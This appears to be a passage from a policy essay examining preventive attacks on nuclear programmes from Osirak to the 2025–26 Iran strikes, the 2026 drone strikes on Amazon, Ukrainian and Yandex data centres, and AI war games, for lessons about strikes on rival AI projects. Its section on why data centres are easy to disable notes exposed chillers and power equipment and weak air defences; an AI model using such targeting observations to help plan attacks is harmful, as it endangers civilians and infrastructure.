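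On these three measures, China appears to be a likely target for the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests diverge. The United States fits less well as a target for China because it is a democracy, and Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one. But this pattern comes from attacks on countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it may not hold between the United States and China, which both can.

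A companion study, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's progress toward a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and Fuhrmann reports that the Germans lost a few months' production as a result. In 1991 many American bombs missed Iraqi nuclear sites, and other sites survived because the United States didn't know they existed.

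*Attacking the Atom* also reports that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before any bomb was imminent. At that stage, international law gives an attacker the least support, and the attacker has the least evidence that the target would ever build a weapon. But waiting for better evidence gives the target time to disperse and fortify its facilities.

### Osirak, 1981

France built the Osirak reactor for Iraq, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspected it. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in September 1980, in the first days of the Iran–Iraq War. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

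American officials later credited the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor with sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But in *Revisiting Osirak*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A bomb can be made from plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or from highly enriched uranium, and with its reactor gone, Iraq turned to enrichment. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

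Osirak was not the centre of a weapons effort. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) explains that Iraq meant to use the reactor to develop know-how, in case it later acquired another that was better at making plutonium and free of inspections. Diverting fuel from Osirak would also have been risky, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed (CNAS 2012).

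After the raid, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter that CNAS quotes. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, since Saddam Hussein was fighting Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. If he would have started a secret programme regardless, the raid set him back by destroying his reactor and leading France to stop helping him. But Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid prompted his decision, in which case Iraq wasn't yet trying to build a bomb when the reactor was destroyed.

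Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor didn't lead to a war between the two countries. Iraq was already at war with Iran and shared no border with Israel. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge, but Fuhrmann writes that when it sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, they showed little interest. Iraq did fire Scud missiles toward Dimona during the 1991 war, but they landed nowhere near it.

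### Syria and Stuxnet

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to do it. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy for his air force but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or an announced justification.

Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor provoked very little backlash, and few leaders condemned it. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel said nothing officially until 2018. Because neither government admitted what had happened, President Bashar al-Assad was under less pressure to retaliate. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and civil war broke out there in 2011.

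Of all the strikes on nuclear programmes, this one comes closest to a clean success. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* offers a hypothesis that fits this case, which is that the result depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a supplier. A country partway there might give up or try harder. One that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its scientists and officials have a stake in rebuilding, so an attack could bring a bomb sooner. There are too few cases to confirm the hypothesis, but it is useful for judging what happened in Iran.

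The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing the speed of its centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced roughly a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009. Estimates of the delay run from a few months to about two years, but Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising throughout, and its commitment to enrichment did not weaken. Iran did not retaliate with armed force, but it expanded its cyber forces, which American officials blamed for attacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco in the years that followed.

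Stuxnet is decent evidence that hidden sabotage can stay below the level of war, but its makers were attacking a much weaker country that took months to realise it was under attack.

### The bombing of Iran in June 2025

In early 2012, when newspapers were full of talk about an attack on Iran, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) judged in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack was less likely than the coverage implied, because Iran, though autocratic, had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that bombing would work. Israel had needed to hit only one site in Iraq and one in Syria, whereas Iran had spread its programme over many sites, possibly including secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild without foreign help.

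No attack came for thirteen years. In 2024 Iran and Israel fired directly on each other's territory for the first time, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme the following June. This sequence fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about earlier conflict, although Iran had also moved much closer to a bomb by then. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, technically a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

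Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, and the United States joined near the end. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one, at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about that plant on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing prevented them. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material.

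The uranium is an even bigger gap in what is known. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that his agency believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it can't check because Iran hasn't let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The bombing therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by an unknown amount and left the outside world knowing less about the uranium Iran already had. Fuhrmann and Kreps's doubts look partly justified, because the attackers could destroy a dispersed programme's known plants but not a stockpile and a plant they couldn't find.

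Iran responded by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, one limited salvo at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on 24 June. For a while, the episode seemed to show that nuclear-armed states could bomb even a large and advanced programme and return to peace within two weeks.

### The war that began in February 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating over the nuclear programme, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran* (2026). The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that the attackers' stated aims were regime change and the destruction of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

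Iran fired at Israel, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq, and its targets in the Gulf included commercial data centres. The fighting also endangered nuclear sites outside Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone had damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the Emirates on 17 May, and that the plant had to use diesel generators.

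Pakistan mediated a conditional ceasefire on 8 April, and on 14 June its prime minister announced a peace agreement in the form of a memorandum of understanding. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that the truce broke down about two weeks later, when Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha, but by September the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) listed the conflict as worsening.

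In early December 2026 the war continues at a lower intensity. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that the two sides were trading strikes, while the United States said it was blockading Iran's ports and Iran claimed control of the strait. British maritime authorities had logged five attacks on tankers in the region since the previous Friday. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen have repeatedly hit Saudi oil and military sites, according to ABC News. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that on 1 December President Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says diplomacy is still possible but that the Americans "bombed the negotiating table".

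Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed closing the Strait of Hormuz among the ways Iran might retaliate, so the closure can't have surprised the attackers. They attacked anyway, which is consistent with the statistical finding that expected retaliation does little to deter an attacker who feels threatened enough.

Nobody outside Iran knows what the two attacks have done to its nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports that Grossi told the IAEA's board in September that the agency had been unable to verify the programme for more than a year. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) says that Iran continues to deny developing nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that it has built one. Its motive to do so has presumably grown, since two nuclear-armed states have attacked it twice, and the second attack killed a leader who had issued a religious ruling against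 such weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis implies that attacking a programme as advanced as Iran's could speed up work on a bomb. After 18 months, the evidence from Iran neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

The strikes of June 2025 may have helped cause the war of 2026. They left a large stock of uranium unaccounted for, and a state that can't see what its enemy has may attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. But the hostility was decades old, and regime change was one of the war's stated aims in February. The safer conclusion is that the strikes failed to settle the dispute and removed the inspections that might have calmed it.

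### Two plans against China that came to nothing

Iraq, Syria and Iran were much weaker than their attackers. China in the 1960s is a closer match for today's rivals, because it was a large state that others expected to become a great power.

President Kennedy thought that China's system of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had a bomb. According to Fuhrmann, he considered using tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, among other options. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, without success. Under President Johnson, a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

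Officials based that decision partly on the likely toll of war and partly on a lower estimate of what China would gain, or in RAND's terms, a smaller expected shift in power. The estimate held up well. China did not use its bomb to dominate Asia, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. This is one of the few pieces of evidence on what happens when a feared project goes ahead, the quantity called *b* in the opening section. One peaceful outcome can't establish that the risk was low, but it shows that serious people can be badly wrong about a rival's future power.

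In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had only a few dozen warheads and few ways to deliver them. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Americans signalled that they would be deeply concerned. In October China's leaders left Beijing, put their forces on alert and began border talks with Moscow. No attack came, and historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders seriously intended one.

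The 1969 crisis is the best evidence in the nuclear record about the danger of expecting an attack from another nuclear power. The Soviet threat led China to negotiate, as supporters of MAIM would predict. It also put a nuclear-armed country on alert, when a false alarm could have been disastrous. Moscow wanted to weaken a rival, but in the longer term it pushed China toward the United States.

### The states that nobody attacked

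Attackers choose their targets, so the record makes attacks in general look safer than they are. Suppose that governments considered 20 attacks, ten with a 5% risk of a wider war and ten with a 60% risk. If they carried out only the safer ten, historians would probably find one war or none, and might conclude that such attacks are fairly safe, even though the average risk across all 20 was 32.5%.

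Some attacks that states considered but did not carry out appear to have risked war. Fuhrmann thinks that war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely, if Indira Gandhi had gone through with the raid on Kahuta, which she had approved but which was called off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, and William Perry, then the defence secretary, said it was "prepared to risk a war". A diplomatic deal, which later collapsed, made the attack unnecessary.

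There are also very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2012, Osirak and al-Kibar, and neither started a war. Even if each had carried a 50% risk of war, there would have been a one-in-four chance that neither led to one. The two attacks on Iran bring the total to four. One led to 12 days of fighting and the other to a war of more than nine months. These cases don't establish a 50% risk either, because the attack of February 2026 was an attempt to bring down a government, and nobody has proposed doing that to stop a Chinese training run.

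Above all, none of the countries attacked in these four cases had nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, but neither acted. The only attack on a nuclear-armed country in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's attempt to hit Dimona in 1991. Israel didn't retaliate, largely because the United States pressed it to stay out of the war. Iran has since fired missiles at Israel and at American bases without provoking a nuclear response. These episodes show that a conventional attack on a nuclear power doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. But the nuclear powers that were attacked were far stronger than their attackers and never had to fear losing their arsenals.

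### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and its future course is uncertain. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. It is sensible to treat the record of attacks on nuclear programmes the same way.

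Nuclear programmes leave physical traces. Before June 2025, inspectors could estimate Iran's stockpile of its most highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but governments still argued about what Iran intended. No equivalent measure exists for AI, so anyone attacking an AI project would have worse information than Israel had about Iran. The 1991 bombing of Iraq shows how much an attacker can miss when information is poor.

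Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site. Fuhrmann named six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If an attack on each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six would be about 53%. Leading AI developers also use many sites and can rent more, so they are more like Iran. The closest equivalent to Iraq's Osirak reactor is the small number of plants that make the most advanced chips, and many of the proposals Hatz reviews treat chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. But the most important of those plants are in Taiwan and supply American companies too, so destroying them would cripple the attacker's own industry.

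Iran's uranium seems to have outlasted the plants that produced it, even though it was heavy, radioactive and hard to move. A trained model can outlast its data centre much more easily, since copies may exist elsewhere. An attack also can't take away what the developer has learned.

Civilian use has offered nuclear sites little protection. Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr, a power plant that West German companies had been building for Iran, and Osirak was attacked even though it was officially a civilian reactor. Suspicion of civilian reactors had some basis, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosive in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Civilian and military uses are even harder to separate in AI, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and train a new model. A strike would therefore hurt many people who had nothing to do with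 AI development, possibly including customers in neutral countries, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think that this alone would stop an attacker.

How quickly a target could rebuild depends on the country. Iraq lost its French supplier, Syria never recovered its reactor, and Iran had the people to start again. An American company could move faster than any of them. In 2024 xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, although replacing that many destroyed chips could take longer. China would find it harder to rebuild because American export controls restrict its supply of the best chips. A six-month delay would have mattered little to Iraq, which needed ten years to get near a bomb, but it could erase a lead in AI.

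The lesson of Osirak that best applies to AI is that an attack can make a state more determined to build what the attacker fears. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq had nuclear ambitions but no weapons programme until the attack led it to start one. If AGI is still only one of Beijing's aims, as Stokes believes, bombing Chinese data centres could make it the central one, and the project that followed would probably be secret, military and much better protected. The United States has less room to increase its efforts, because its companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but an attack could still persuade Washington to take over their work and hide it.

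The nuclear record is least helpful for judging the chance that an attack would grow into a general war. Osirak, al-Kibar and Stuxnet suggest that a weaker country may take a limited attack without escalating, but Iran shows that even a weaker country may fight for months. The only evidence on a strike between nuclear powers comes from the crisis of 1969, when the Soviet Union, the stronger side, held back when faced with a few dozen Chinese warheads, and China now has more than 600.

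## Attacks on data centres in wartime

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres. People studying possible strikes on AI projects can now draw on these cases as well as on attacks on nuclear reactors and enrichment plants. However, all three countries were already at war, and none was trying to stop a rival from building AGI.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Early on 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Soon afterwards, a drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these are thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on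 data centres.

The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the firefighting did further harm. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region stopped working properly. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The American military does run some of its computing on AWS, and several news organisations reported that it had used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

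AWS confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, after further drone attacks (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026)). About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Modern War Institute adds that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, to be legitimate military targets.

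AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. In April it lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many by using backups. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so even a company as rich as Amazon may need well over a year to restore a region during a war.

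### Russia's strikes and Ukraine's reply

Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites much harder in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Moscow was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

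The attacks then came almost daily. On 25 September Russian forces damaged a data centre belonging to the company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. A day later they hit one belonging to Cosmonova, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026)). The Russian defence ministry said it had used Geran attack drones in strikes on two more operators, Omega Telecom and Kyivstar (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). By early October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies.

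Many of these sites were in ordinary city buildings, and the attacks harmed people nearby. On 27 September Russia struck a Kyiv data centre twice and injured three people, two of them children (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026)).

The defence ministry justified the campaign by saying that the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. It also posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox". Kyiv looked for ways to protect its networks and also retaliated.

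On the night of 7 October, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The site shut down completely. It houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). At first it wasn't clear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre, because it is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that serves arms makers. But on 9 October drones disabled part of a second Yandex site, in the Kaluga region, and on 11 October they shut down a third, in Vladimir, which houses the remaining supercomputer.

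President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centres were retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, saying that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and was still doing so. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that the three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts and made up half of Yandex's data centres in Russia. The outages affected email, taxis, food orders and payments. Yandex has not said whether the supercomputers survived.

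Ukraine later hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte and a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Experts expect repairs to take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

Only 15 days passed between the Russian strike of 23 September and the fire at Sasovo. Ukraine might have attacked Yandex anyway. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, points out that Ukraine had spent months striking infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, though never their data centres. Ukraine's retaliation was also heavier than the original attacks in one respect, because it hit every site where Yandex kept a supercomputer, while Russia had mostly hit internet and hosting companies.

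### Iran's threat to AI data centres

In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). He was more specific in an interview that CNN broadcast on 30 November, saying, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (quoted in Landymore, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, 2026). Landymore notes that the sites Iran hit in March were not AI data centres, so Rezaei was threatening a new kind of target.

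Rezaei predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century", with losses for every family in America (Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). That looks exaggerated. AWS lost all its capacity in Bahrain and part of its capacity in the Emirates in the spring, yet its sales reached a record in the second quarter. Investors might react more sharply to the loss of a large AI campus, but most of the American AI industry's computing power is outside the Gulf.

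The threat was probably also aimed at Gulf governments. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Al Jazeera that Rezaei was also addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, hoping they would talk Washington out of another attack. Gulf governments have staked much of their economic future on hosting American AI companies, so the threat is a sensible way for Iran to put pressure on them.

Israel's caretaker prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was seeking American approval for new strikes on Iran at the time. The Global Times, citing Axios, reported on 2 December that President Trump had denied giving that approval and had said there should be no new attack until Israel had a stable government. Trump said this on 29 November, the day before the broadcast, so the interview can't have persuaded him, though Rezaei's October warning might have influenced him. Axios added that Trump could change his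 mind at any time.

On 5 December, Landymore still described an attack on AI data centres as something Iran might do. It is hard to say what would trigger one. The American naval blockade is still in place, and Rezaei, who spoke of the United States restarting the war, has not said how large a strike would count. MAIM's red lines are unclear in the same way, and here the threshold is unclear even for an air raid, which is easy to see.

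### Why data centres are easy to disable

Data centres are large and can't be moved. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives their average size as about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a football pitch. The original plan for Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that Iran has threatened by name, covered ten square miles. Unlike an air force, which can move its bombers to another country when it expects an attack, a data centre's owner can only move the data.

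A very large campus is also hard to destroy completely, but an attacker can disable it by hitting the power and cooling equipment its computers depend on, which usually stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn, says that losing a few chillers can be enough to shut a data centre down. Generators and gas turbines are similarly exposed.

AI makes data centres more dependent on cooling. According to the Modern War Institute, an ordinary rack of servers uses 5 to 15 kilowatts of power, while a rack of AI chips uses more than 100. Almost all of this power turns into heat, so one AI rack gives off as much heat as 50 domestic fan heaters. If the cooling fails, operators have to switch the chips off within minutes or the heat will destroy them.

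The industry is also putting more of its computing power in fewer places. Ukraine had to hit three sites to affect 115 megawatts of capacity. A single site under development in Texas would have 11 gigawatts, almost a hundred times as much. Most owners have prepared for spies and saboteurs on the ground with fences, cameras and controlled entry, but these don't stop drones.

Replacing destroyed chips can take longer than repairing the building that housed them. Yandex's supercomputers use A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects that Russia couldn't easily get more. An American company could buy new chips, but it would have to compete with everyone else building data centres.

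### Protection and recovery

Backups have been the most successful defence so far. They kept Datagroup running and helped most of AWS's customers in the Gulf recover. But they have to be far enough from the original site to escape the same attack. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and was more than its system was designed to withstand.

The design assumes that failures are mostly unrelated. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But an enemy who attacks one zone will probably attack the others too, which makes the calculation useless. Yandex learned this within a week. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company moved work to its other sites after the Sasovo attack. After the Vladimir attack,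 Yandex advised customers not to rely only on its infrastructure. It also arranged for three competitors to host some of them. One was VK Cloud, whose parent company also owns VKontakte, and Ukraine soon hit VKontakte as well.

A backup preserves an AI developer's model but does not replace lost computing power. A bank's website can run on a modest number of rented servers, whereas a large training run needs tens of thousands of the best chips in one place or linked by very fast connections. A developer that lost its main data centre campus might be unable to train its next model for months.

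Dispersing computing across several sites reduces the damage from any single attack. The Global Times, citing Reuters, reports that the Emirates is considering several smaller data centres instead of its large campus, along with air defences and underground protection. Each smaller site needs its own power, cooling and guards, and a training run that spans several sites needs expensive links, so dispersal loses some of the savings that led companies to build huge campuses.

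Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, has suggested "missile defense on data centers" in the Middle East. Russia's experience shows the limits of air defence. Its defence ministry claimed to have intercepted 129 Ukrainian drones in a single night in late September (Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026)), and Yandex lost three sites within the next two weeks. If an enemy sends 40 drones at a data centre and the defenders have an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each one, it is about 33%. A single drone may do little harm to a building the size of a football pitch unless it hits the chillers.

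Concrete or earth can protect the servers, but some cooling equipment has to stay at the surface to release their heat. Walls, nets and spare chillers would probably be cheaper than a bunker and would work well against small drones. None of these measures would stop a large ballistic missile.

The danger is already affecting companies and governments in other ways. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that insurance for data centres in the Gulf is getting more expensive. After the second strike, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drones. Krieg doubts that Iran's threats will make Gulf states give up on AI, but expects the threats to affect where companies build and what they pay. Microsoft promised in September to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030.

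### Whether a peacetime strike is now more thinkable

These attacks are good evidence that a state can use cheap weapons to disable a data centre, including one that houses AI supercomputers deep inside a nuclear-armed country. Before March, this was only a claim in think-tank reports. The attacks are much weaker evidence that a state could stop a rival's AI programme this way. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the loss of Yandex's sites to have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind. Nobody has tried to disable dozens of a leading developer's sites at once.

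These attacks also provide almost no evidence about the chance that a strike would start a war, the quantity called *e* in the test for a limited strike. Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than four years, and the United States was bombing Iran before Iran hit Amazon's data centres. When a government is already doing most of what it can to its enemy, attacking one more kind of target adds little to the conflict. The same attack between countries at peace would be the first act of a war, or at least the victim might see it that way.

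Still, a peacetime strike may have become easier to imagine. In seven months, three governments carried out a kind of attack that apparently none had used before. Iran and Russia both justified it by saying that civilian data centres did military work, and an American or Chinese government could say the same of almost any large AI company. Yandex reported no injuries at Sasovo or Kaluga, so officials might expect such a strike to cause few or no casualties. Military planners can also study the results. Winter-Levy called the March strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and didn't expect later ones to be limited to the Middle East.

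The history of other infrastructure, however, suggests that familiarity with a target doesn't remove the fear of what follows an attack. Air forces have bombed power stations and oil refineries in many wars since the 1940s, but no nuclear-armed state has openly bombed another's in peacetime. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centres to be safe from all but the most aggressive attacks because they lie within their own countries' borders. Yandex's location inside Russia didn't protect it from Ukraine, but Russia had already invaded Ukraine, which had little left to fear from retaliation.

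Ukraine's reply may also discourage other states from similar attacks. Hu Xijin wants China to answer a strike on its data centres by hitting American ones, and such retaliation seems more plausible after October. The United States has more to lose in such an exchange than any other country, since it has the largest AI industry and is concentrating it in a few very large sites. American officials could conclude from Sasovo that Chinese data centres are easy targets, but they would have to conclude the same about the ones in Texas.

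The attacks of 2026 have probably made strikes on data centres much more likely in a future war between the United States and China, but only slightly more likely in peacetime. The peacetime risk may be greatest in third countries. Iran hit American companies in the Gulf, where it could hurt them without having to reach American soil. Both American and Chinese companies are now building heavily in Johor, Malaysia. The Modern War Institute finds it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly and thinks diplomatic pressure is more likely. But each year more of a country's AI computers are abroad, where a rival government could attack them without bombing that country's homeland.

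## What war games about advanced AI have shown

Researchers can't watch a government decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, so some ask people to act out the decision in a war game. The players take roles such as the American president or the head of a Chinese AI company, face an invented crisis and say what they would do. Most war games about AI are tabletop exercises, in which the players talk and negotiate for a few hours.

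### How a game works

In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics in Britain and the United States have developed since 2018, four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It commits to these choices before learning what the others are doing, and it can keep them secret.

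The facilitator running the game then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Each team has a budget and scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power, which affect how well its actions work. In one game, a player acting as China put large resources into secret moves from the first turn. China rolled badly for two rounds but still built a strong advantage in cyber power.

A team can win by safely building AGI or something equally transformative, or by holding a large lead in one kind of power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if someone builds transformative AI without enough safety work.

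A few runs of a game can't give the probability of an attack. If players attack in two runs out of four, the true rate for that game could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. If they attack in 15 runs out of 43, it is probably between about a fifth and a half. But extra runs only give a better estimate of how often players attack in that game. If the facilitator makes sabotage easy, even a thousand runs won't show how often players would attack if it were hard.

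### Attacks by the side that is behind

The early evidence comes from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included people from university courses, student groups, think tanks, AI companies and insurers.

In "quite a few games", the country that was behind joined with its technology company and attacked to stop the leader from getting transformative AI. The paper doesn't say how many. Its example is a cyber operation in which China and the Chinese company Tencent try to halt a project at Alphabet, Google's parent company, or steal the technology. Some games also ended in conventional fighting, and in a few of them players used nuclear weapons.

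Players representing China were more likely to use physical force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. A government may therefore attack out of fear of an accident as well as fear of domination. Teams that fell behind didn't always attack. Sometimes a theft or breakthrough upset the balance late in the game and nobody responded. Several teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, so there was no single winner for the others to fear.

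Fighting never improved the outcome in the games. It destroyed data centres, set back safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip plants, mainly to get computing power. That set American companies back significantly, but interruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI development without stopping it.

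Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. Players also seemed to think that cyberattacks broke fewer norms. Even so, the organisers regard the theft of a model or its methods as one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale war late in an AI race. A team that had led for hours could discover that its rival had caught up, with no time left to recover. Theft is the mildest form of preventive action in most proposals, so even mild action to hold a rival back may be more dangerous than it looks.

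Running the games made the organisers much more worried about direct military conflict over AI. They expect a country that is behind in AI to feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its independence, because it may see the leading country's AI as a threat to its existence.

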